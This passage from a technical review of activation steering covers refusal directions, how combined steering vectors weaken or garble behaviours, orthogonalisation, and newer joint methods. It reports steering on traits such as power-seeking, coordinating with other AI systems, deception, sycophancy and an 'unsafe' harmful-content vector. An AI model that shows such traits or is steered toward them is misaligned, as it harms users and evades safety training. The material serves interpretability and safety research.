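Removing the usual refusal direction from each vector eliminated only 13% of the increase in Qwen2.5-7B, 45% in Qwen2.5-14B and 15% in Llama. Removing the learned direction eliminated nearly all of it in Llama and more than all of it in the Qwen models. So most of the increase comes from the part of each vector along the learned direction, rather than the part along the usual refusal direction.

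This is compatible with the strong correlations that Li and colleagues found, because the usual direction could be a good marker of the problem without being its main cause. For example, suppose a vector's effect on refusal is a + 3b, where a is its overlap with the usual direction and b is its overlap with another one. If a and b are equal for every vector, the effect is always 4a, so it correlates perfectly with a, but removing a eliminates only a quarter of it.

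The learned direction fits both explanations. Because Li and Kasneci trained it on the model's output, it could point to something that already represents refusal or to something that later layers convert into refusal. The Qwen results also fell below the rates without steering, so the edited vectors now strengthened refusal. That is more than we would expect from removing an unwanted overlap alone, though the training rewarded it.

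Other evidence shows that later layers matter. When Ong and colleagues left out the matrix W and applied their probes directly to the steering vectors, the rank correlation for new vectors fell from 0.35 to 0.29 in Gemma-3-4B, from 0.39 to 0.34 in Gemma-3-12B and from 0.35 to 0.25 in Qwen. The test may understate the role of later layers, because the matrix covers only four or five layers and treats them as linear. It also covers side effects in general, not refusal in particular.

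In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) built refusal vectors in three ways. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, but the connections in later layers that carried their effects overlapped by about 90%, and those found for one vector also worked for the others. Vectors with low cosine similarity can therefore have the same effect on refusal, which is another reason cosine similarity can fail to predict a vector's effects. However, all three vectors were built to change refusal, so the experiment doesn't show that a hallucination or sycophancy vector uses the same connections.

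There may also be different kinds of refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that one direction is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, but even five don't reliably control refusal in more general contexts. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B are most separate at layer 20, while intervening on one kind at layer 31 also affects the other. The confidence interval for the layer 31 effect barely excludes zero, but the effect is consistent with different kinds of refusal sharing some mechanisms for producing the words.

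The simplest version of the first explanation, that a single refusal direction accounts for the side effects, is therefore wrong for most of the models tested. A version with several directions is still possible but hard to distinguish from the second explanation. Wollschläger and colleagues found that even perpendicular refusal directions can affect each other in later layers, so whether a direction counts as part of refusal depends partly on how those layers process it. A more direct test would be to add Li and Kasneci's learned direction on its own and measure refusal layer by layer. If the refusal reading changed immediately, that would support a shared set of directions. If it changed only several layers later, comparing vectors at the steering layer could not reveal the side effect.

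## Does adding several steering vectors produce all the intended behaviours?

Adding several steering vectors usually produces the intended behaviours only in part. When researchers apply several vectors together and judge the resulting text, each behaviour tends to be weaker than when its vector acts alone, and the text sometimes becomes garbled. Yet Mueller and colleagues found that the effects of two interventions added up almost perfectly when measured with a probe on a model's last layer. Researchers faced similar questions years earlier, when they tried to do arithmetic with words.

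### King minus man plus woman

Before transformers, language software often represented each word by an embedding, a single fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues proposed that relations between words correspond to differences between their embeddings. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" should give a vector whose nearest word is "queen". If this worked in general, concepts such as royalty and gender would combine by addition.

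A standard test covered 14 relations, such as singular and plural or country and currency. Researchers running it normally excluded the three input words from the possible answers. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) shows that this exclusion raised scores. When the input words were allowed, the nearest word was the starting word ("king" in the example) in 93% of cases and the added word ("woman") in another 5%.

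Even when the input words are excluded, the arithmetic may contribute little to a right answer, because a word like "bananas" is probably already one of the closest to "banana". Linzen got 70% of the plurals right by picking the nearest neighbour of the starting word, and 45% by moving in the opposite direction to the one the method uses. The full method beat these shortcuts in every category, and its overall accuracy was 60%, compared with 24% for the nearest neighbour. So the differences between word vectors carry information about relations, but less than the headline scores suggested.

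Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the test with 40 relations and 98,000 questions. Accuracy fell as the correct word got farther from the input words. They also cite earlier work in which a trained method recovered some relations that vector addition had missed, so the embeddings contained information that addition could not recover. According to *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020), the central problem is that the vector differences are not similar enough from one word pair to the next.

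The same mistakes are possible with steering. If a model already writes short, polite replies, adding a brevity vector and a politeness vector will seem to work even if the vectors do nothing. So a test of the combination also needs results from the unsteered model.

### Is the joint direction the sum of the single ones?

One way to test additivity is to build a vector for "A and B" directly and compare it with the vector for A plus the vector for B. The result depends on how the researcher builds the single vectors. Suppose deception adds u to an activation, flattery adds v, and the two together add a further w that neither adds alone, perhaps because the model recognizes a con artist's patter. The joint vector, from replies with both concepts minus replies with neither, is

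u + v + w

If the researcher builds each single vector from replies without the other concept, the two vectors are u and v, and their sum lacks w. But if half of the examples on each side contain the other concept, the single vectors are u + w/2 and v + w/2, which add up to the joint vector, u + v + w, however large w is. The test can't fail in this balanced design, so passing it is no evidence about whether the model treats the combination as something new.

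*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* uses a third design to steer eight personality "functions" from Carl Jung's psychology, such as introverted thinking and extroverted intuition. Jung's theory is controversial, and the researchers use it only as a set of labels. Models role-played more than 2,100 characters and answered a questionnaire that scored each character on every function. To find the direction for one function, the researchers subtracted the average activation of the ten lowest-scoring characters from that of the ten highest-scoring ones. To find a joint direction for two functions, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and did the same.

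They then looked for the weights a and b that bring av₁ + bv₂ as close as possible to the joint direction, which they scaled to length 1. The length of what remains is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 if the single directions explain nothing. The averages for twelve joint targets were:

| Directions used for the fit | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two matching functions | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
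| Two unrelated functions | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |

A remainder of 0.38 means that the fitted sum has a cosine similarity of √(1 − 0.38²), or about 0.92, with the joint direction. This is high, but even the wrong functions, with a remainder of 0.77, reach a similarity of 0.64, so the function directions evidently have a lot in common. Gemma's lower remainders are not clearly better, because for half of its joint targets one of the two weights was 0.15 or less, which means the sum came almost entirely from one function.

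The fit also makes the sum look more accurate than a plain sum would be, because the weights were chosen to give the closest match. For introverted thinking plus extroverted intuition in Llama, the best weights were 0.93 and 0.25, so adding the two directions in equal amounts would have given a worse match. With only ten characters in each group, though, some of the remaining difference must be noise. The researchers did not steer with the fitted sums, so we don't know whether the missing part matters for behaviour.

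### How strong is each vector after combining?

Even if the directions add perfectly, a developer has to decide how strongly to apply them. Take four steering vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. Their average is

(v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)/4

which contains each vector at a quarter of its strength. Its total length is √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5. The plain sum keeps each vector at full strength, but its length is √4 = 2.

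| Combination of four vectors | Push towards each behaviour | Total push |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Sum, rescaled to length 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Plain sum | 1 | 2 |

The total push from the combined vectors matters because a strong enough push in any direction makes a model write nonsense. Developers often tune a single vector to be about as strong as it can be without ruining the text. Adding four such vectors doubles the total push, while averaging them gives each behaviour only a quarter of the push it was tuned for.

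Overlap between the vectors changes these numbers. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of c, their sum pushes towards each behaviour with strength 1 + c. In Llama-3.2-3B, *ORBIT* reports a cosine similarity of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. At length 1, adding the first pair would reduce the push towards each tone to 0.55 times its original strength, and adding the second would raise it to 1.46 times. The paper's vectors for personality traits also differ in length, by a factor of up to 2.8 at one layer, so the longest has the most influence on a plain sum. Which vector is longest varies between layers.

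### One layer or several?

In an early study, *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) compared merging steering vectors with inserting them at different layers. They built vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: preferring quick rewards (myopia), seeking wealth, being agreeable, opposing immigration, and echoing the user's politics. They measured each behaviour by the model's answers to two-choice questions.

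They summed or averaged the five vectors, with or without tuned strengths, and then added or subtracted the result, which gave eight variants. Only myopia changed substantially in the intended direction. Wealth-seeking hardly changed, and the effect on immigration was generally the opposite of what was intended. Some merged vectors made the model give the same answer to nearly every question. Averaging reduces each vector to a fifth of its strength, which could explain the weak effects but not the reversed ones.

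Inserting the vectors separately, at layers 11 to 15, worked better. Myopia and wealth-seeking changed about as much as they did with their own vectors alone. The effects on agreeableness and immigration were smaller and less stable. Political sycophancy did not change, but its vector had barely worked alone either. At moderate strengths, the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

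It isn't obvious why adding the vectors at separate layers should help, because the residual stream carries them forward and the activation at layer 15 should still contain all five. Van der Weij and colleagues suggest that each vector disturbs the others' activation patterns less when they are added at separate layers. But they also tried 81 strengths for the separate vectors and only fixed settings for the merged ones, so they had more chances to find a strength that worked for the separate vectors.

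In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) also added vectors at separate layers, in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, they added a vector for the reply's language at layer 6 and one for conciseness at layer 14. This generally did worse than a prompt asking for a short answer in that language, on a score that combines language, brevity and relevance, and the results varied a lot between languages. Combining the language vector with a refusal-related one did better than the corresponding prompt.

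Kang and colleagues relate this difference to the angles between the vectors. The language vector is almost perpendicular to the refusal-related vector but overlaps slightly with the conciseness vector in late layers. This evidence is weak because the study has only three attributes and even the larger overlap is small. The two prompts also differ in difficulty, since models readily follow a request to be brief.

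Their examples show that such scores can be generous. Llama-3.1-8B was asked how vaccinations work and what herd immunity is. It replied in broken German that vaccines protect against infections, and that no infection means no illness and no pain. Kang and colleagues list this as a success. The reply is short, in German and about vaccines, but it never mentions herd immunity.

### Thirty-six writing styles

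Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, ran a much broader test on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 36 styles such as a formal tone, emojis, rhyme and screenplay format. For each style, they built a difference-of-means vector and chose the layer (16 or 20) and strength that expressed the style most while keeping average coherence at 75 or more out of 100. A language model judged both style expression and coherence.

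Some vectors did not work well even when used alone. Bullet points, a formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the ten easiest styles to produce in both models, while rhyme, screenplays and tweets were among the ten hardest. Many vectors that worked on short questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?" lost much of their effect when the task was to write an email or a summary.

Subbiah and colleagues then combined vectors in four ways:

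- The orthogonalized sum removes from the second vector the part that points along the first, then adds both at their tuned strengths.
- Separate layers applies each vector at its own layer and tuned strength.
- The tuned mean multiplies each vector by its tuned strength and averages the results.
- The unit-norm mean scales every vector to length 1, averages them, and multiplies the average by one shared strength.

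These are the scores on the short questions with two styles. The loss is how far average style expression fell, in points out of 100, compared with using each vector alone.

| Method | Qwen: loss | Qwen: coherence | Llama: loss | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized sum | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
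| Unit-norm mean, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit-norm mean, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

On their own, the vectors scored about 75 in Qwen and 72 in Llama, so even the smallest losses were more than a fifth of the original expression. Only the unit-norm means kept the text coherent. At layer 20 in Qwen, they also had the smallest loss, but one style in each pair tended to dominate, with average scores of 63.0 for the stronger style and 49.7 for the weaker.

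Adding the vectors at separate layers did not have the advantage that van der Weij and colleagues found, and in Llama it produced the least coherent text of any method. The first three methods are harder to compare with one another, because the orthogonalized sum and the tuned mean both revert to separate layers when the two styles have different best layers.

The researchers also combined up to four vectors on the email and summary tasks, where the judge rated each style from −2 to 2. With every method, the styles were expressed less strongly as more vectors were added, and with four vectors most methods scored zero or below. These scores are low partly because many single vectors were already weaker on these tasks. Text steered with the unit-norm means stayed coherent, and became more so as the number of styles increased.

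### Why do the behaviours get weaker?

These losses seem to contradict the near-perfect additivity that Mueller and colleagues found. There are at least four possible explanations.

Subbiah and colleagues scale each steering vector to length 1, average them, and multiply the mean by a shared strength of about twice the average length of the original vectors. At layer 20 in Qwen the strength was 58, so an average vector there has a length of about 29. If the vectors are perpendicular, each of two styles gets a push of 58/2 = 29, and the combined push has a length of 41. With four styles, each gets only 14.5 and the combined length falls to 29. Going from two styles to four should therefore reduce expression and improve coherence, and it did. They also suspect that the strength has to rise with the number of styles.

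The orthogonalized sum and separate layers have the opposite problem. They largely preserve each vector's tuned strength, so two perpendicular vectors give a total push about 41% larger than one. Many of the single vectors were probably already close to the point where the text starts to break down. This would explain the low coherence, and most styles are also hard to express in garbled text. We don't know how small the loss would be at the best possible strength, because Subbiah and colleagues did not retune the strengths for each combination.

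**Saturation.** *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses what happens as a single vector gets stronger, first in a simplified model and then in eleven real ones. The probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve that flattens at high strengths. The probabilities of most individual words rise, peak and then fall, as the model concentrates on a handful of words. There is therefore a range of strengths at which the concept is common but the text is still varied.

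Two vectors could cause the losses by pushing the model past the peak, where most words become less likely. The flattening can't explain the losses, since it would only stop a style from getting stronger. The theory covers one vector at a time and assumes each text contains only one concept, so applying it to combinations is a guess.

**What the researchers measure.** Mueller and colleagues measured log-odds with a probe, while Subbiah and colleagues had a judge rate the text. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the next word can be an ordinary word, a word typical of style A or a word typical of style B. Each steering vector makes its own style's words 20 times as likely relative to all the others:

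| Steering | Ordinary word | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Vector A | 28% | 69% | 3% |
| Vector B | 28% | 3% | 69% |
| Both | 17% | 42% | 42% |

Vector A raises the log-odds of style A by 3.0, and vector B lowers them by 1.1 because its words take up some of the probability. With both vectors, the log-odds of style A rise by 1.9, exactly the sum of the two effects. Yet the probability of style A is 42%, down from 69% with its own vector alone. The interventions are perfectly additive, and a user would still see less of each style. (Real text has more room, because a formal email can also contain a rhetorical question in the next sentence.)

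Subbiah and colleagues compared the joint result with what each vector achieves alone, so if the second vector weakens the first style, that counts as a loss. To test additivity, they would also need to know how much the first style appears when only the second vector is active. The losses they measured are therefore compatible with additive effects but don't show that the effects were additive.

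Some behaviours conflict in meaning, so a reply can't easily be both terse and rambling, for example, however good the vectors are. Outright contradictions should be rare in the four-style sets, which come from a benchmark for personalized writing whose designers chose complementary styles. Some sets still look awkward, such as one that combines the style of a tweet with headers and another that combines intense emotion with a formal tone. These conflicts probably add to the loss for some combinations, but they wouldn't explain why coherence collapses with some methods and rises with others.

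Steering strength is the best-supported explanation for the losses, because it predicts both the weak but coherent output from averaging vectors and the garbled output from summing them. The difference in measurement is enough to explain the apparent contradiction with Mueller and colleagues. Saturation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on these combinations, and conflict seems to be a secondary cause.

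### Safety traits

Writing styles are easier to judge than safety concepts. A judge can see emojis in the text, but whether a false statement is deceptive depends on what the model would otherwise say. Developers also usually want to add styles but remove safety problems, and a method might be better at one than the other.

Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *SYNC*, compared averaged and separate vectors on traits closer to safety, in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They steered four traits together in one experiment (power-seeking, wealth-seeking, abandoning ethical limits, and coordinating with other AI systems) and three in another (evil, hallucination and sycophancy). The score is the slope of a judge's rating as the steering strength goes from negative to positive, so a higher slope means more control and a negative one means that steering works backwards. With difference-of-means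 vectors, the slopes were:

| Trait | Llama: averaged | Llama: separate layers | Mistral: averaged | Mistral: separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 0.026 | 0.216 | 0.063 | 0.037 |
| Wealth-seeking | −0.001 | 0.039 | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Abandoning ethical limits | 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| Evil | 0.011 | −0.018 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
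| Hallucination | 0.070 | 0.059 | 0.206 | 0.407 |
| Sycophancy | 0.034 | 0.222 | 0.154 | 0.299 |

Wicaksana and colleagues conclude that merged vectors interfere destructively, but a difference in steering strength could explain part of their result. Averaging four vectors leaves each at a quarter of its strength, while the separate vectors keep their full strength at the same setting. If effects grow in proportion to strength, the averaged slopes should be about four times smaller even without interference. In Llama, the separate slope for power-seeking is eight times as large as the averaged one, which suggests another cause as well, but for coordinating with other AIs it is less than three times as large. In Mistral, three of the four slopes in the first group were smaller with separate layers.

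The researchers repeated the comparison with vectors trained to change the model's output. Across both kinds of vector, applying them at separate layers gave a higher slope than averaging them in 11 of 14 cases in Llama but only 6 of 14 in Mistral. The worst case was hallucination in Mistral, where the trained vectors had a slope of 0.515 when averaged and −0.462 when applied at separate layers. The negative slope means that using the vectors at separate layers to reduce hallucination would, on average, have increased it.

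## Do orthogonal or jointly trained directions solve the problem?

The most common fix for overlapping steering vectors is to make them orthogonal (perpendicular). This removes the overlap but leaves most of the side effects. Some newer methods train several directions together, or steer only when a detector finds a problem. These methods have done better, but the tasks used to test them leave out most of the combinations that matter for safety.

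### Removing the overlap

Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, the standard procedure, handles the vectors one at a time. It keeps the first vector unchanged and subtracts from the second the part that lies along the first. If both have length 1, that gives

v₂' = v₂ − (v₂ · v₁)v₁

The procedure then rescales the result to length 1. Next, it takes a third vector, subtracts the parts along both finished vectors, and continues the same way for any remaining vectors.

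Orthogonalising vectors one at a time gives results that depend on the order, because the first vector keeps the component they share and the second loses it. Suppose a deception vector is (1, 0) and a flattery vector is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. If deception is first, it stays at (1, 0) and flattery becomes (0, 1). If flattery is first, it stays at (0.6, 0.8) and deception becomes (0.8, −0.6). Symmetric orthonormalisation avoids this by adjusting all the vectors at once. In this example, it turns each vector by about 18 degrees, leaving it with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to its original.

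Perpendicular vectors may still be the wrong ones for steering. In the earlier example, the model's own directions for deception and flattery, w₁ and w₂, have a cosine of 0.5. Using Gram-Schmidt to remove the flattery part from w₁ turns a good steering vector into w₁ − 0.5w₂, which is a good probe because it is the clean reading direction r at three quarters of its length.

If the overlap comes from mixed training examples instead, the result depends on the orthogonalization procedure. Suppose v₁ = w₁ + 0.5w₂ and v₂ = 0.5w₁ + w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular. Symmetric orthogonalization recovers w₁ and w₂ exactly, while Gram-Schmidt leaves the half unit of flattery in v₁ and turns v₂ into a multiple of w₂ − 0.5w₁. The symmetric method succeeds here only because the two vectors are contaminated equally.

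### Perpendicular personality traits

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested the repair on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They steered Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B up and down on each trait and asked interview questions. GPT-4o-mini then rated the answers for all five traits on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average difference between steering up and steering down, ignoring its sign:

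| Vectors | Llama: target trait | Llama: largest side effect | Ministral: target trait | Ministral: largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.08 | 3.08 | 2.40 | 2.62 |
| Perpendicular (symmetric) | 3.14 | 2.86 | 2.34 | 2.24 |

Making the vectors perpendicular reduced the largest side effect by only 7% in Llama and 15% in Ministral, and it remained about as large as the intended effect. For example, steering Llama towards extraversion lowered neuroticism by 3.1 points with the original vector and by 2.5 with the perpendicular one.

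The perpendicular vectors kept most of their strength in this study, although *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author, reported a substantial loss. But fluency fell; for openness, it went from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering down. The original scores of 5.0 and 3.8 come from the earlier paper, so other differences between the studies may have contributed to the drop.

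After Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization, Llama's vectors for conscientiousness and extraversion had the opposite of their intended effects. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order of the vectors, but that can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting a vector's projections onto the others never leaves a remainder that points away from the original. A more likely cause is that they used QR decomposition, a standard matrix routine that can return a vector with its sign flipped.

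One reason the side effects survive is that perpendicular vectors can all point partly in the same direction. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1), and five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with a single direction. If that direction ran from unpleasant to pleasant, like the one Scherbakov and colleagues found, all five vectors would still change how likeable the model is. The ratings fit this explanation, since the four desirable traits mostly rose together while neuroticism fell. But the ratings might also have moved together because the judge assumed that an outgoing speaker is agreeable, and the fractions in the results suggest that each score averages only eight to ten answers.

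### Eight hundred perpendicular vectors for writing code

A more extreme case comes from a 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with 2,048 numbers in each activation. The researcher started with a vector that, when added at layer 8, made the model answer in Python code. An optimiser then searched for another vector, perpendicular to the first, that led to the same activations at layer 16. The researcher repeated the search many times, requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code.

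A shared direction is a poor explanation this time. The new vectors were about 20 units long, compared with 7 for the original. Among 800 perpendicular vectors of that length, the typical component along any one direction is at most 20/√800, or about 0.7. Unless a component that small is enough to produce the behaviour, later layers must turn many different directions into the same behaviour.

The optimiser was set up to find vectors that duplicate an effect, so the experiment doesn't show that vectors built from examples of different behaviours would also share one. The new vectors' extra length also matters, because those the researcher shortened to 7 units stopped producing code. At full length, they may work only by pushing activations far outside their normal range. Still, a cosine of zero between two vectors doesn't guarantee that they have separate effects on behaviour.

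Two steering vectors can also point in different directions and have almost the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding a random perpendicular direction to a vector for formality, politeness or sentiment hardly changed its effect. The angle between two steering vectors therefore partly reflects components that have little effect on the model's behaviour.

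### Setting a level instead of adding a push

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, use the geometry differently. They write the part of an activation that lies in the plane of two steering vectors as

z₁v₁ + z₂v₂

and solve for z₁ and z₂. They then set each number to the level they want, such as the average for examples without the trait, and leave the rest of the activation alone. An activation already at that level gets no push, and the order of the traits doesn't matter.

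Despite the paper's title, its method writes with the original, overlapping vectors. Only the directions used to read z₁ and z₂ are perpendicular to the other trait's vector. This combination of reading and writing directions is the one needed under the simple model of overlapping concepts.

They tested their method on multiple-choice questions with Llama 2 7B Chat. For each pair of traits, they measured how much one trait's score varied as they changed the strength of the other. For strongly overlapping traits, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs (cosine similarity 0.87), this variation averaged 1.51 with ordinary addition and 0.83 with their method.

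Much of the gain seems to come from setting levels rather than from handling the overlap. Wealth-seeking and myopia barely overlap (their cosine is 0.028), yet the variation in wealth-seeking fell from 0.57 to 0.22. Ogasawara and colleagues also tried setting strongly overlapping traits one after the other instead of solving for both at once. The variation was 0.36 for the trait set last and 0.98 for the trait set first. The average, 0.67, is lower than 0.83, so the main benefit of solving for both is that neither trait varies more because it was set first.

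They also tried to make a model less sycophantic without making it cold. The numbers are the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the answer showing the trait:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Less sycophancy, more warmth (addition) | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Less sycophancy, more warmth (setting levels) | 51.5 | 43.0 |

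The new method recovered some of the lost warmth, but the model was still much colder than before. Few of the training examples were warm without being sycophantic. Adding such examples might help more than better geometry, as decorrelated data did for probes.

### Learning the directions together

Another approach is to learn the vectors jointly, so that training can account for conflicts between them. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains personality vectors in sequence, each on activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted. The paper leaves safety traits to future work.

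MAT-Steer, from Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, learns one vector and one gate for each attribute:

h' = h + g₁(h)v₁ + g₂(h)v₂ + g₃(h)v₃

Each gate is a small logistic classifier that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every token. In a question about how immigration "harmed" the job market, the bias gate might open on "harmed" and stay closed on "the". Training makes the steered activations of bad examples resemble those of good ones. It also penalises gates that open on good examples, gates that open too often on bad ones, and steering vectors that aren't perpendicular to each other. After steering, the method restores the activation's original length, which limits how much steering can change it overall.

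A single joint intervention raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on a test of truthfulness, from 48.1% to 57.6% on toxicity and from 51.8% to 60.3% on bias. The best competing steering method reached 58.6%, 54.1% and 58.1%. However, each test measured only one of the three attributes.

Making the vectors perpendicular contributed the least. Training without penalties scored 53.8% on the truthfulness test. Adding only the penalty for overlapping vectors raised the score to 54.4%, while adding only the penalty for opening gates too often raised it to 56.7%. Restoring the activation's length added another two points in the full method. The main drawbacks are that the method needs labelled examples for every attribute and a search for the best layer and penalty weights.

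MAT-Steer is hard to compare with setting levels. Ogasawara and colleagues used the same three benchmarks but couldn't reproduce the data split. Their unsteered model scored 89.0% on toxicity, so it had far less room to improve than the one in the MAT-Steer paper.

K-Steering drops the fixed vectors altogether. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, train one small neural network to recognise all the target behaviours from an activation. To steer, they calculate which small change to the activation would most increase the network's scores for the wanted behaviours and reduce those for unwanted ones, then move the activation that way:

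h' = h − α∇L(h)

Here L is low when the wanted scores are high and the unwanted ones are low, and ∇L is its gradient. With a linear classifier and this loss, the gradient would be the same for every activation, so the method would add a fixed vector. With a nonlinear classifier, the change that makes the tone more empathetic can depend on whether the text is already casual.

The K-Steering experiments combined up to three conversational tones or debate styles at a time in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For every combination and method, the researchers searched for the largest steering strength that kept the text coherent. This makes the comparison fairer than one with fixed strengths, which Subbiah and colleagues used for their combinations. K-Steering beat averaged difference-of-means vectors in every setting.

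Most of the evidence comes from a classifier that reads the model's last layer and has the same design as the one that does the steering. Oozeer and colleagues also used a language model to judge the text in 15 cases, and its judgment of which method was stronger matched the classifier's in 10 of them. Random guessing would match at least that often about 15% of the time, and the 15 cases were those where the classifier measured the largest differences. The method also must calculate a gradient while the model runs, and several large steps can ruin the text.

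### Conceptors

A conceptor represents a concept by many directions instead of one. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, collect activations for a concept and find the directions along which they are strongest. If σ is the average squared strength along a direction, the conceptor multiplies that part of an activation by

σ/(σ + 1/α²)

where α is a setting called the aperture. Strong directions pass through almost unchanged, and weak ones nearly disappear. To steer, the researchers either replace the activation with this filtered version or mix the two.

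Conceptors can be combined with AND, OR and NOT. If two conceptors have the same main directions and keep fractions a and b of one of them, NOT keeps 1 − a, and AND keeps

1/(1/a + 1/b − 1)

OR follows from the other two. The results look like this:

| Direction | A keeps | B keeps | A AND B | A OR B | A AND NOT B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important to both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Important only to A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
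| Important to neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

AND keeps only directions that matter for both concepts. Unrelated concepts share few such directions, so AND removes nearly everything. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main directions for political leaning and sentiment overlap by about 0.19, while those for views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights overlap by about 0.50.

A developer who wants to remove both deception and flattery would use NOT deception AND NOT flattery. Here, AND combines the two filters; it doesn't mean "write text that shows both concepts". The combined filter keeps most directions that matter to neither concept, and it does the least damage when the concepts have little in common.

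The behavioural evidence that overlap matters is weak. In Gemma-2-2B, AND raised the probability of choosing an answer with both concepts from 0.26 to 0.32 for politics and sentiment, and from 0.29 to 0.34 for abortion and LGBTQ rights. The gain was no larger for the second pair, even though its concepts are related. AND NOT was more useful. Targeting abortion but not LGBTQ rights raised the probability of abortion-only answers from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered the probability of LGBTQ-only answers from 0.31 to 0.22.

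Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that mixing in the filtered activation produced runaway, usually repetitive text in 13% of settings, compared with 30% for their difference-of-means baseline. Fully replacing the original activation with the filtered one steered more strongly but produced runaway text in 38% of settings. The baseline was unusual because it subtracted the average for random sentences instead of the average for the opposite concept.

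A bigger obstacle to using these conceptors for safety is that each one covers both ends of a scale, such as left and right, so it strengthens the subject without determining which end the model favours. The political conceptor raised the probability of left-leaning answers from 0.64 to 0.80, amplifying a lean the model already had. A conceptor built from honest and deceptive replies wouldn't necessarily make the model more honest.

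### Taking a steering vector apart

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) try to separate the concepts mixed together in a single steering vector. They match each activation from the positive examples with the most similar one from the negative examples and take the difference. They then train a sparse autoencoder with only 16 features to reconstruct each difference from a few directions. Language models describe what steering with each direction does and discard unclear or redundant directions.

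An "unsafe" vector built from harmful and safe replies contained directions for cyberattacks, explosives and manipulation. It also contained directions that made the model call a request illegal, so a developer who used the whole vector would push the model towards harmful content and refusal at the same time.

Hiramatsu and colleagues measured how consistent a vector is by having a language model name the main concept the vector added to each of 128 replies, then comparing the names. In Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15, the average similarity was 0.19 for the unsafe vector and 0.55 for its parts. The parts scored higher on average in seven of eight comparisons. Some of this improvement comes from discarding unclear directions, but the autoencoder's directions usually scored higher than random candidates that went through the same selection.

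The researchers claim only that the parts have distinct effects, which is a more useful standard than being perpendicular. The method might also separate a companion concept that nobody has labelled. For example, the autoencoder could give flattery its own direction if flattery appeared in only some of the deceptive examples, but probably not if it appeared in all of them. The study didn't test several parts together, and most of the parts it found are topics, which are easier to tell apart than deception and sycophancy.

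### Steering only when needed

Side effects on ordinary text matter less if the steering vector is usually off. A method called CAST steers only when the input meets a learned condition. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have used CAST to detect harmful behaviour and steer refusal.

*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) uses two detectors, one for false claims in the user's latest message and one for pressure to agree. Each detector sets the strength of its own steering vectors, which act on a few attention heads and fade after the first words of the reply.

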